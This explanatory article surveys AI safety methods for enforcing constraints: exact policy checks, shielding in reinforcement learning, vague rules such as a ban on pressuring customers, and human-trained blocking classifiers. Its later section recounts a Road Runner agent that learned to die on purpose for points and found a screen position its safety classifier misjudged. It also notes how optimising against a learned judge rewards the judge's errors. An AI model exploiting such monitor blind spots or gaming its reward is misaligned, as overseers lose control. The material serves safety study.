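# Which AI safety methods need an exact test for violations, and what happens when the constraint is a vague human value

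## Constraints, violations and what it takes to check them

In AI safety, a constraint is a condition that a system's behaviour must satisfy, unlike a goal, which the system should pursue as far as possible. Some methods for enforcing constraints block forbidden actions while the system runs, others train the system to avoid them, and a few limit what the system can do without ever checking for violations. Their guarantees range from mathematical proof to a measured drop in bad behaviour. Most of these methods need some way to recognise a violation, but they differ a good deal in how reliable it has to be. A method that works well for a spending limit may be of little use for a ban on manipulation, because nobody can write down a correct test for manipulation.

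Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent, a language model that chats with customers and can use software tools to look up orders and issue refunds. The retailer gives it two rules. It must never refund more than £500 without a manager's approval, and it must never pressure a customer. A programmer could write a test for the first rule in a few minutes. The test checks whether the requested refund exceeds £500 and, if it does, whether the database contains a manager's approval. This is an exact check, meaning a procedure that always halts and always correctly determines whether the behaviour violates the constraint.

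Nobody knows how to write such a program for the second rule. The retailer could pay people to read transcripts and label the ones that contain pressure. It could also train a classifier on those labels, or prompt a language model with the rule and a transcript. Either would be a learned judge, a trained model that estimates whether a violation occurred. The program's output, the person's label and the judge's score can all serve as the violation signal, which is the information a method uses to detect that the system broke the constraint or was about to. Even with better judges, some conversations would remain borderline, because informed people disagree about them and no further fact would settle who is right. A constraint with such cases is a vague constraint.

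Companies already sell exact checks suited to rules like the refund rule. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a service that intercepts the tool requests an agent sends through its gateways and tests each one against deterministic policies before the tool can run. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example very close to the retailer's rule, in which only a user named John may process refunds, and only refunds of "$500 or less". The code below it permits a refund only when the amount is less than 500, so a request for exactly $500 fails the test even though the English rule allows it. This mistake is easy to fix, but it shows that the program checks only the condition in its code, and somebody has to make sure that condition is the one the business wanted.

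### States, actions and policies

Many of the formal methods start from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of the agent's environment. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each step. A policy, written π(a | s), is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network. If the agent cannot see the whole state, the model is called a *partially observable* MDP, and the policy has to rely on observations.

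Customer service fits this form. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes the model behind τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents in retail and airline settings. The hidden state consists of a snapshot of the company's database and the customer's private context, including identity and preferences. The agent can either call a tool that reads or changes the database, or send the customer a free-form message. Tool calls have deterministic effects, while the customer's replies are random. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) uses the same formalism for agents that manage customer records, and adds that one visible turn of dialogue can contain several tool calls before the reply.

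The retailer's two rules depend on different parts of this model. The function c(s, a) equals 1 when action a in state s violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. For the refund rule, c(s, a) = 1 exactly when a is a refund of more than £500 and the database part of s holds no approval. A program can read both the refund amount and the approval record. The pressure rule concerns the free-form messages and their effect on the customer, whose half of the state the agent never sees directly.

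Even an exact database comparison can depend on ambiguous rules and targets. τ-bench scores an agent by comparing the final database with a target state, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts this as a strength because it removes subjectivity from the scoring. But *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) summarises audits of the benchmark, which found that small ambiguities in the policy rules or the targets can change whether a run counts as a success. These ambiguities arise before the comparison, when people write the rules and choose the targets.

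### Three ways to lack a cheap exact check

Sometimes the fact exists but takes a lot of work to establish. For example, the database may show a manager's approval when a colleague actually used the manager's login. A phone call would settle it, but the retailer cannot call about every refund.

A retailer in that position might train a classifier to spot suspicious approvals. The classifier gives a signal for every case, but the signal is sometimes wrong. The retailer can measure how often by making the phone calls for a sample of cases. The sample gives a true positive rate (the share of real violations that the classifier flags) and a false positive rate (the share of acceptable cases that it flags). Both rates have a clear meaning because there is a fact about whether each case is a violation.

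The rule against pressuring customers does not always settle whether a conversation violates it. Suppose the agent truthfully tells a hesitant customer that a discount ends at midnight, and mentions it again ten minutes later. Two people could read the whole transcript, know everything about the customer's state of mind, and still disagree about whether this was pressure. In such cases, a judge's score does not estimate a hidden fact. At best, the score predicts how particular people would label the conversation, so a false positive rate has no meaning until someone specifies whose labels count.

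The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* makes the same distinction. In relative borderline cases, the question has an answer but we lack adequate means of finding it. In absolute ones, no inquiry could settle the question. Some murder cases in which the suspect had an identical twin were undecidable until detectives learned that twins have distinct fingerprints. No comparable discovery will reveal the minimum number of grains in a heap. The first two ways of lacking a check involve relative borderline cases, where money or better instruments can help, and the third involves absolute ones.

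The third diagnosis can be made too soon, because some questions that seem vague have answers. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions the question of where a snake's tail begins, and the answer is where the rib cage ends. Much of what looks vague about pressure may also be an empirical question that takes a lot of work to answer. British consumer law is a useful test, since its drafters had good reason to be precise. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, a commercial practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence. Deciding whether it does means taking account of factors such as timing, location, abusive language and whether the trader exploits a consumer's vulnerability, but the section gives no formula for weighing them. Undue influence, in the definition quoted by the consumer organisation Which?, means exploiting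 a position of power to apply pressure in a way that "significantly limits" the consumer.

The official guidance *Understanding unfair commercial practices* gives the example of a trader who starts work on a customer's roof and then uses the half-finished job to pressure the customer into letting the work continue. The guidance considers whether such conduct would be likely to make the average consumer decide differently. That is an empirical question, which an experiment with real customers could partly answer. But no experiment will establish how large a limitation has to be before it is "significant".

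### Hart's park and the limits of drafting

The best-known account of why rules leave some cases unsettled comes from legal philosophy. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called these debatable cases a penumbra around the core of settled ones, and argued that in the penumbra the person applying the rule must make a decision "which is not dictated to him".

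Three years later Hart returned to the example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, where he called the problem open texture. The chapter traces it to two handicaps. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their own aim is unsettled for the cases they did not foresee. Whoever banned vehicles from the park chose quiet over cars, but did not choose between quiet and a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, since the question had not come up. The second handicap is more troublesome for anyone hoping to recover the right answer from the rule-maker's intentions, because there may be no intention to recover. The retailer that wrote "never pressure a customer" presumably meant to exclude threats and badgering, but it may have had no view about a second truthful reminder of a deadline.

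One response is to replace the vague word with a list of precise features, such as a limit of one mention of any deadline per conversation. Hart described this as freezing the meaning of a rule. It makes the rule predictable, but it also settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". Under the deadline limit, a customer who asks the agent for a reminder at 11 p.m. would not get one. Whether precise features work well depends on the subject. Very few circumstances change how people regard a killing, so the law can have a rule against killing with a short list of exceptions. Circumstances matter far more to what counts as a fair price or reasonable care, so there the law keeps the vague standard, and a regulator fills in the details beforehand or a court does so afterwards. Refund limits seem to suit a precise rule, and pressure seems to need a vague standard.

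Even precise wording does not remove the problem altogether. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) stresses that open texture is different from vagueness. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for the *potential* vagueness that remains in even the most exact expression and appears only when something unexpected happens. For example, "refund" looks exact enough until the agent issues a £600 gift voucher, or two payments of £300 on the same afternoon.

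A rule can also be clearly worded and still give a foolish result. Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the original debate, asked whether the ban on vehicles in the park would apply to a working military truck that a group of patriots wants to mount there as a war memorial. He thought nobody could apply the rule without asking what it was for. Schauer replied that the example works only because a truck is so obviously a vehicle, and he defended accepting some bad results to keep officials from rewriting rules as they go. Much the same argument supports a deterministic gate on an AI agent. The gate will occasionally make a customer who plainly deserves £600 wait until Monday, but it also prevents customers from talking the agent into exceeding the limit.

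Schauer observed that some rules, judged by their wording alone, have only borderline cases. Montana, for example, once told drivers only to be "reasonable" and "prudent" about their speed. The pressure rule is less vague, because the roofer is a clear violation and a polite answer to a question about opening hours is clearly not one. A judge could label each case as a violation, acceptable or borderline, and people could decide the borderline ones. This is sensible, but it isn't an exact check, because where the borderline cases begin is usually unclear too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "Any finite number of intermediates just delays the inevitable." Several philosophers reject this higher-order vagueness as an illusion. If they are right, the three categories could have exact boundaries, but somebody would still have to find them.

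### A precise rule that no one can check in full

Even if none of this applied and the forbidden behaviour were a single, perfectly defined event, an exact check might not exist. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each may run. No program may ever perform one specified operation, which the paper pictures as opening a safe. A rulebook counts as checkable if every program it covers has a finite certificate that a verifier can confirm, and the verifier always halts. The certificates can be any length, and the search for one can take any amount of time.

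Pérez-Acle proved that, under these generous terms, a rulebook can cover exactly the unsafe programs, but no rulebook can cover exactly the safe ones. The first part is easy to show. If a program opens the safe at step 1,000, the certificate is the number 1,000, and the verifier runs the program for that many steps and checks that the safe opens.

The second half is a reduction from the halting problem, the question of whether a given computation ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can answer this question in every case. For any machine M and input w, one can mechanically build a program that internally simulates M on w, then opens the safe if and only if the simulation halts. Opening the safe is the violation, so the program is safe exactly when M never halts on w. If a rulebook certified every safe program and no unsafe one, one could run M on w while searching for a certificate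 that the constructed program is safe. Either M would halt or the search would find a certificate, which would show that M never halts. This would solve the halting problem, so the rulebook cannot exist.

One example is a one-line program that tests whether each even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one that is not. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote. The gaps are not limited to enormous programs. For any sound rulebook, there is a safe program about as long as the rulebook's verifier that the rulebook fails to cover. That program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. Under a sound rulebook, no such certificate can exist, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut.

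Real systems have time limits. If programs may run for at most T steps, then "does it open the safe within T steps?" is decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and see. But Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs the gatekeeper's own checking procedure on itself and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. Any prediction that arrives well before the limit is therefore wrong, and a checker that is right about every program must take roughly T steps on this one. In the worst case, then, an infallible check of the code is no faster than running the program in a sandbox. Actual computers also have finite memory, but a perfect check still takes on the order of 2^m steps for programs with m bits of memory.

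The theorem applies to clearing whole programs in advance, in a language that can express any computation. Comparing the amount of a single refund request with 500 is still easy. A system can also intercept the forbidden operation when it occurs, or admit only a restricted class of programs. The eBPF verifier, which screens programs that extend an operating system's kernel, admits only those it can prove safe and so rejects some harmless ones. The theorem also assumes that the forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm", and the pressure rule specifies no such event. A precise rule can therefore be impossible to check completely, and many cases under a vague rule may still be easy to decide.

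### Four questions to ask of a method

Four narrower questions are therefore more useful for assessing a safety method than "can we check the constraint?"

1. When does the method need the violation signal? The AWS gateway needs it before each tool call. So does a shield, a component that removes or replaces actions after which nothing could prevent a violation, or after which one would be too likely. Other methods need the signal only during training, or only on a sample of cases that people can label at leisure, and some never need it. A phone call to the manager is useless as a signal in the first setting and perfectly good in the third.

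2. Over which cases must the signal be right? A proof about every state and action needs a signal that is correct on every state and action, including ones that no customer will ever produce. A claim about next month's conversations needs much less. The impossibility in Pérez-Acle comes from the word "every", and it eases once the gatekeeper has to admit only a recognisable class of harmless programs.

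3. What errors does the guarantee tolerate? The kernel verifier may reject safe programs as long as it never admits an unsafe one. A statistical guarantee may survive errors in both directions if someone has measured their rates. Vague constraints make even this question awkward, because raters who disagree about a borderline conversation leave no agreed answer against which to count an error.

4. Does chance supply the cases that the judge sees, or does an optimiser select them? In simulations Pérez-Acle drew 2.2 million random programs and tested each for a fixed number of steps. About 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test wrongly passed up to 30.2% of the unsafe ones, the share rising with program length, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Against programs written to defeat a particular checker the picture reversed. Of eight checkers, the one that simulated the program for its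 whole time budget was always right, and the other seven were wrong about their own adversary at every budget tried. Ordinary customer conversations are probably more like the random programs. A training run that rewards the agent whenever a judge finds no pressure is closer to the adversary, because it reinforces whatever behaviour the judge scores well, including behaviour that the judge scores wrongly.

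## Shielding: blocking actions with a computed safe set

A gateway that tests refund requests checks each one only when the agent makes it, but some violations become unavoidable earlier. Suppose the retailer adds a rule that the agent must pay any promised refund within 30 days. An agent that promises £600 before a manager has approved it has not yet broken either rule. If the manager then refuses, the agent will have to break one of them. A program that only compares refund amounts with £500 would miss the mistake of promising the refund before it was approved.

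Shields catch this kind of mistake. Before the system runs, an algorithm works backward from the forbidden states to find the safe set, which contains every state from which the agent can keep avoiding them whatever else happens. While the system runs, the shield allows only actions certain to keep the agent in that set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error. Without a shield, the agent would have to try harmful actions to find out that they are harmful.

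### The water tank

The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, a controller opens or closes the inlet valve. The valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second when open and nothing when closed, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out of the tank. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Within these limits, the agent should use as little energy as possible, and it has to learn how energy use depends on the water level.

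Alshiekh and colleagues wrote the constraint in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step":

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

Under the second line, if a valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. The third line applies the same rule to opening. These are all *safety* properties, meaning that any violation shows up after finitely many steps. "The tank will eventually be full" is not a safety property, because no finite record could refute it. A standard procedure turns such a formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the record step by step and enters an error state as soon as a violation occurs.

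The algorithm also needs an abstraction of the environment, a simplified model that keeps only what matters to the constraint. For the tank, the model includes the water level and the valve but not the heater. It lists what could happen next without giving probabilities. It must include everything the real tank can do, though it may also include behaviour the real tank never shows.

Combining the automaton with the abstraction gives a game with 602 states. The controller moves the valve, an imaginary opponent picks the flows, and the controller wins if the game never reaches the error state. Since the opponent may pick any flows that the abstraction allows, a winning strategy works for all of them. If the water does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts this as a win for the controller, so the guarantee does not cover those cases.

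The algorithm solves the game by growing a set of dangerous states, starting with the bad states D₀. Each round forms Dᵢ₊₁ by adding to Dᵢ the states where every available action could lead into Dᵢ. The algorithm stops when a round adds nothing, and the states outside the final set form the safe set W. The shield permits action a in state s exactly when every possible next state lies in W. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph and that current methods can handle environments with billions of states.

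### A ten-litre tank, by hand

The full calculation is easier to show with a smaller tank that holds 10 litres, measured in whole litres. Levels 0 and 10 or more are bad. Each second, the level changes by 0, +1 or +2 if the valve is open, and by 0 or −1 if it is closed. A state consists of the level (1 to 9), the valve setting, and how many more seconds the valve must keep that setting (0, 1 or 2), so there are 54 states besides the bad ones.

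The first round finds the states where the tank could run dry or overflow in the next second and the controller can't prevent it. The tank may run dry if the level is 1 and the valve is closed and must stay closed. It may overflow if the level is 8 or 9 and the valve is open and must stay open. Each of these three combinations can occur with one or two seconds left to wait, so there are six dangerous states.

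Round two goes back one more second. If the valve must stay closed for two more seconds at level 2, the level could fall to 1 with one second still to wait, which is one of the dangerous states from round one. If the valve must stay open for two more seconds at level 6 or 7, the level could reach 8 or 9 with one second still to wait, which is also dangerous. Round two therefore adds these three states to the dangerous set. Round three adds none, because a controller that is free to move the valve always has a safe action. The safe set has 45 states.

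The shield follows directly. Whenever the valve is free to move, it permits these actions:

| Valve now | Level 1 | Levels 2–3 | Levels 4–7 | Levels 8–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | open only | open or stay closed | stay closed only | stay closed only |
| Open | stay open only | stay open only | close or stay open | close only |

The shield blocks opening the valve at level 4 because three seconds of maximum inflow would bring the level to 10, even though opening it breaks no rule for at least two seconds. The highest level at which the valve may open is therefore 3, seven litres below the top. The margin is the same in the 100-litre tank, where the computed shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. In both tanks, the valve may close only when there are at least 4 litres of water.

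Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield built this way enforces the specification whenever the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, and that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action would have a non-zero chance of leading to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

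A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. The learning algorithm must then accept a list that changes, which only some popular algorithms do. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. It works with any agent, including one already trained without the shield.

Replacing actions complicates learning. If the agent chooses "open" and the shield substitutes "stay closed", the reward comes from an action the agent did not choose. The designer can punish the rejected choice or credit it with that reward. In both cases, the final policy may still contain unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. This keeps more of the agent's preferences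 and lets it learn about several actions in one step.

The experiments tested shields in four settings. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. In one of them, it also had to avoid staying on a bomb for more than two steps. The shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds to compute, and only the unshielded robots received negative rewards. A simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. On the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents reached the same optimal policy, but the shielded ones reached it much sooner. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation and left the score about the same.

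The Seaquest agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. Outside a simulator, a shield needs another source for those numbers.

### Capping the chance of a violation

Probabilistic shields use a Markov decision process with actual transition probabilities and permit a small amount of risk, instead of assuming that an opponent always picks the worst outcome. That assumption makes sense for the flow in a water tank but less sense for a delivery drone. A freak gust could always blow the drone into a building, so a shield that treated every such gust as certain might never let it take off.

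Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy could achieve from s′. In other words, the calculation assumes that the agent takes action a and then behaves as safely as it can. The shield permits a if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky one.

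The threshold can change the route. Könighofer and colleagues simulated a delivery drone in a grid of buildings where the wind had a 5% chance of displacing it at each step. The unshielded drone learned the shortest and narrowest path. Shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% over 20 steps still let it fly between the buildings, a little further from the walls. A shield that allowed no risk sent it around the buildings and lowered its final reward. The drones that were allowed a small risk learned faster and received more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one allowed no risk.

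A 5% threshold limits the risk of each action, not the total risk over a run. Each action's risk is calculated on the assumption that the agent acts carefully afterwards, but nothing makes it do so, and it can take another 5% risk at the next step. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) proved a bound on the total risk in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. If the agent always knows its state, starts in a safe one and never runs out of permitted actions, a per-action limit of λ keeps the chance of a violation within n steps to at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 5% and n = 20, this bound is 64%, though the actual chance may be far lower.

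Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, in general, no shield can both limit the total chance of disaster and permit every policy that respects the limit. Their counterexample has only five states. A coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and an exit that certainly leads to disaster. The total chance of disaster must not exceed 50%. A policy that would take the bad exit in only one of the rooms is acceptable, because the agent enters that room half the time. A policy that would take it in both rooms is certain to fail. But the shield's decision depends only on the room the agent is in. It must either permit the bad exit in both rooms, which permits the policy that always fails, or block it in at least one, which interferes with an acceptable policy.

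Heck and colleagues responded by giving up some permissiveness to keep the guarantee. Their shield first permits only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's proposed choices and adds each one only if the worst-case total risk stays under the limit. In a simulated power-management task with a 1% limit, an agent that optimized only for reward failed 47.9% of the time, with or without an earlier kind of shield that compares each action with the safest available one. The new shield held failures to 1.0% and permitted 79.2% of the agent's choices. In a drone task with a 20% limit, a zero-risk shield permitted only 20.7% of choices, while the new one permitted 65.6% and reached the 20% limit. The shield can also be expanded while the agent is running, but only between episodes, because updating it mid-episode can let unsafe policies through.

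### When nobody knows the probabilities

All these figures assume the transition probabilities are right. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its method tries each action many times in a simulator and replaces every unknown probability with a confidence interval. The shield must keep the risk below the limit for the worst combination of probabilities within the intervals.

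Robust shields are very restrictive when samples are few, because the probability intervals they use are wide. If an action has never led to a particular bad state in 10 trials, a 95% interval of this kind still allows a probability of up to 31%. After 1,000 such trials, the upper end is about 0.4%. In one version of Pacman, the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. With more samples, the rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities. The robust shields met their safety thresholds throughout. Shields built from simple estimates, which treat the observed frequencies as exact, often fell short when samples were few.

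This method also avoids the two-room problem. The agent starts with a budget equal to the total permitted risk, and at each step it must declare how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities, must not exceed its current budget. Before the coin toss, an agent with a budget of 50% can assign 100% to the first room and nothing to the second, or the reverse, but not 100% to both. Because the agent commits in advance, the shield no longer depends on a guess about what the agent would have done in the room it did not enter. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the ideal version of their shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe one.

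### What every shield takes as given

Whether it deals in certainties, probabilities or intervals, a shield needs three things:

- a label for every state of the model that marks it as bad or not bad;
- a model that covers all the dynamics relevant to the constraint;
- knowledge of which state the agent is in now.

The retailer can provide all three for the refund rules. The database holds the amounts, promises and approvals, a programmer can list how each tool changes them, and the agent can look them up. The retailer can't provide any of the three for the pressure rule, because people disagree about the labels, nobody has a complete model of how customers respond to messages, and the agent can't see the customer's private context.

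Intervals allow the model to be less precise, as long as somebody can list the states and sample from them. But in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' definition, the labels are still an ordinary function from states to facts, with no interval around them. Könighofer and colleagues explain that if the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield does not protect against reaching it.

The need to know the current state is also hard to meet, since most robots have to estimate their state from cameras and other sensors. Researchers have found ways to relax this requirement.

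### Doubt about the current state

Scarbro and colleagues studied an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. An ordinary shield would treat that estimate as correct, so an error could lead it to permit a dangerous turn.

The shield takes a set of plausible states from the network instead of a single state. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to make the set large enough to contain the true state with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%. The shield then allows only the actions that are permitted in every state in the set. For example, if the aircraft could be either left of the centreline or on it, and turning left is unsafe in the first case, the shield forbids turning left.

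They tested this with a simulated wheeled robot in place of an aircraft. The network sorted camera images into 15 states (five positions by three headings), and they calibrated it on 15% of 5,500 images. They then computed the chance of leaving the taxiway or turning too far over runs of up to 30 steps. The conformal shield generally lowered this chance compared with an ordinary shield that used only the network's top prediction. However, the robot sometimes got stuck because no action was safe for every plausible state. With 95% sets, this was fairly rare, and the robot completed its run more often than under the ordinary shield. With 99% or 99.5% sets, the sets included so many states that the robot was very likely to get stuck, and it completed fewer runs.

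The 95% guarantee covers only new images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images, which the team took with the robot at random places on the taxiway. A shielded robot spends its time in different places, so the guarantee may not hold for the images it sees. To guarantee that each permitted action is acceptably safe with 95% probability, Scarbro and colleagues suggest recalibrating on images collected under the shield, but they leave the proof to future work. Their bound of 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ applies only when perception is perfect.

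Probabilistic logic shields keep the uncertainty as a number. Wen-Chi Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, combine logical rules with inputs such as "there is an obstacle ahead, with probability 0.8". The rules turn these inputs into a probability that each action is safe. The shield then multiplies the policy's probability for each action by that figure and rescales so that the results sum to one:

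π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) · P(safe | s, b).

Suppose a car's policy drives on with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4. Braking is always safe, but driving on is safe only if there is no obstacle, which has probability 0.2. After the adjustment, the car drives on with probability 0.23 and brakes with probability 0.77, and its overall chance of a safe step rises from 52% to 82%. The formula never lowers that chance. However, it also never completely rules out an action that has some chance of being safe, whereas the water-tank shield blocks actions outright.

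Both methods depend on the current state being a matter of fact. The aircraft is a measurable distance from the centreline. The calibration images come with true positions, supplied by a person or the simulator. "Obstacle ahead, 0.8" is well calibrated if there is an obstacle in about 80% of the cases that get this score.

The formula would accept an entry such as "this message is pressure, with probability 0.7" from the retailer. For a borderline message, though, that score can at best predict how particular raters would label it, so the shield would only reduce the chance that a randomly chosen rater objects. Better cameras can narrow the set of plausible positions on a taxiway, but they would not resolve a disagreement over which positions count as bad.

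### How one wrong label spreads

A few wrong labels can cause many wrong decisions, because the algorithm works backward from the labels.

Suppose someone mistakenly marks level 5 as bad when preparing the ten-litre tank. Below level 5, an opened valve has to stay open for three seconds, long enough for the water to reach 5, but if the valve stays closed, the tank may run dry. Above level 5, a closed valve may let the water sink to 5, and opening it for three seconds may make the tank overflow. The mistake directly affects 6 of the 54 states, and the algorithm then adds the other 48 to the dangerous set because the controller has no safe move in any of them. No shield exists because the safe set is empty.

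In the 100-litre tank, the same mistake at level 50 does less harm because the water level has room to rise or fall. But the shield would never let the water cross 50 litres, so a tank that started the day below that level could never fill up.

A missing label makes the shield too permissive. If nobody marks level 0 as bad, the computed safe set also includes the three dangerous states near the bottom of the small tank, and the shield no longer blocks closing the valve below 4 litres. If keeping the tank emptier uses less energy, training will steadily push the agent toward letting it run dry, without the shield blocking any step.

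When the constraint is vague, there may be no correct label to restore. In the example of the discount that ends at midnight, raters disagree about a second truthful mention of the deadline. Suppose the customer asks when the offer ends after the agent has already mentioned it, and the retailer forbids the agent to withhold the terms of an offer. If a second mention is labeled bad, every reply to the question leads to a bad state. The customer could ask at any time after hearing about the deadline, so the first mention is dangerous too, and the shield would forbid the agent to mention the deadline in any conversation. If a second mention is labeled acceptable, the agent may mention the deadline freely. The algorithm would certify each shield as correct for its own set of labels.

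## Blocking actions with a classifier trained on human judgments

A shield needs a label for every state before the system runs. If nobody can write a program to supply the labels, a person can instead watch the agent and block each bad action. The person's decisions then train a classifier, which takes over from the person. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this scheme on three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. Their agents are primitive by current standards, but companies now guard chatbots with classifiers that work in much the same way and have some of the same weaknesses.

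### Four and a half hours at the screen

At each step, the overseer saw the game screen and the agent's proposed action. If the action was catastrophic, the overseer replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. "Catastrophic" meant only that the overseer would not accept the action under any circumstances, so nobody had to define the constraint formally.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the team picked one outcome in each game to treat as one. The agent must never move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, or lose a life on Level 1 of Road Runner. Changing the action at the last moment is enough to avoid each of these outcomes, so the overseer never had to look ahead, as computing a safe set requires. A classifier trained on such decisions might block a forbidden refund but allow the earlier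 promise that made the refund unavoidable.

Two members of the team watched the game for about 4.5 hours while it ran slowly. The team then trained a neural network to predict, from the screen and the proposed action, whether the human would have blocked the action. The network blocks any action whose score exceeds a threshold. Saunders and colleagues set the threshold low to avoid letting any catastrophe through, and accepted that the network would also block some harmless actions. The network then screened the agent's actions at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

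In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. The Pong classifier also blocked every attempted catastrophe by agents it had not seen in training, including an agent that the team had first rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner went less well. Without oversight, the agent died at a rate of 0.005 per frame. With the first classifier, the average rate was 0.002. Deaths were rare early on, but after 16 million frames they became almost as common as with no oversight. The agent had learned to gain points by dying at the right moment, which sends the player back to repeat part of Level 1. It earned more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but the agent found another through random exploration. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand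 corner and waited there for the coyote. That position looks different from the others in the game, which is presumably why the classifier misjudged it. Training reinforced the behavior because it earned points, so the agent did not need any notion of fooling a classifier.

To fix this, the team went through the 20,000 frames in the training data, spent only 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained the network. The death rate fell to 0.0001 per frame, 20 times lower than before the fix and 50 times lower than without oversight, but it did not reach zero.

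The classifier also had to keep blocking actions. In a comparison, agents that were penalized but not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. Even after one agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. Saunders and colleagues attributed this to forgetting, since an agent that avoids catastrophes for long enough is no longer reminded of the penalty.

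### The price of rare violations

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one frame, ρ is the number of frames the person must watch for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

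The middle number was small only because an untrained agent makes mistakes all the time, and examples of bad behavior take longer to collect as the agent improves. Once the agent had learned Pong, it attempted a catastrophe in about one frame in 100,000. With an agent that careful from the start, the overseer would have needed 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break, to collect the same 120 examples, even though the network only had to learn that the paddle should stay away from the bottom of the screen.

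The retailer would have the same problem with its rule against pressuring customers. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had people rate the safety of chatbot conversations, which took a median of two minutes per conversation. If one in 1,000 of the retailer's conversations contained pressure, finding 120 examples at that speed would take 4,000 hours.

Saunders and colleagues suggested using agents that seek out catastrophes early, so that the overseer sees more of them per hour. Developers can also invent examples of violations, as they do for the later chatbot classifiers.

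### Why a 1% miss rate can mean a 63% failure rate

A classifier that catches 99% of dangerous actions sounds safe. But misses add up over a run, just as the risks that a shield permits at each step do. If an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To keep that chance to 1%, the classifier could miss only about one dangerous action in 10,000. If deaths in Road Runner are independent, the final death rate of 0.0001 per frame gives a 63% chance of at least one death within 10,000 frames.

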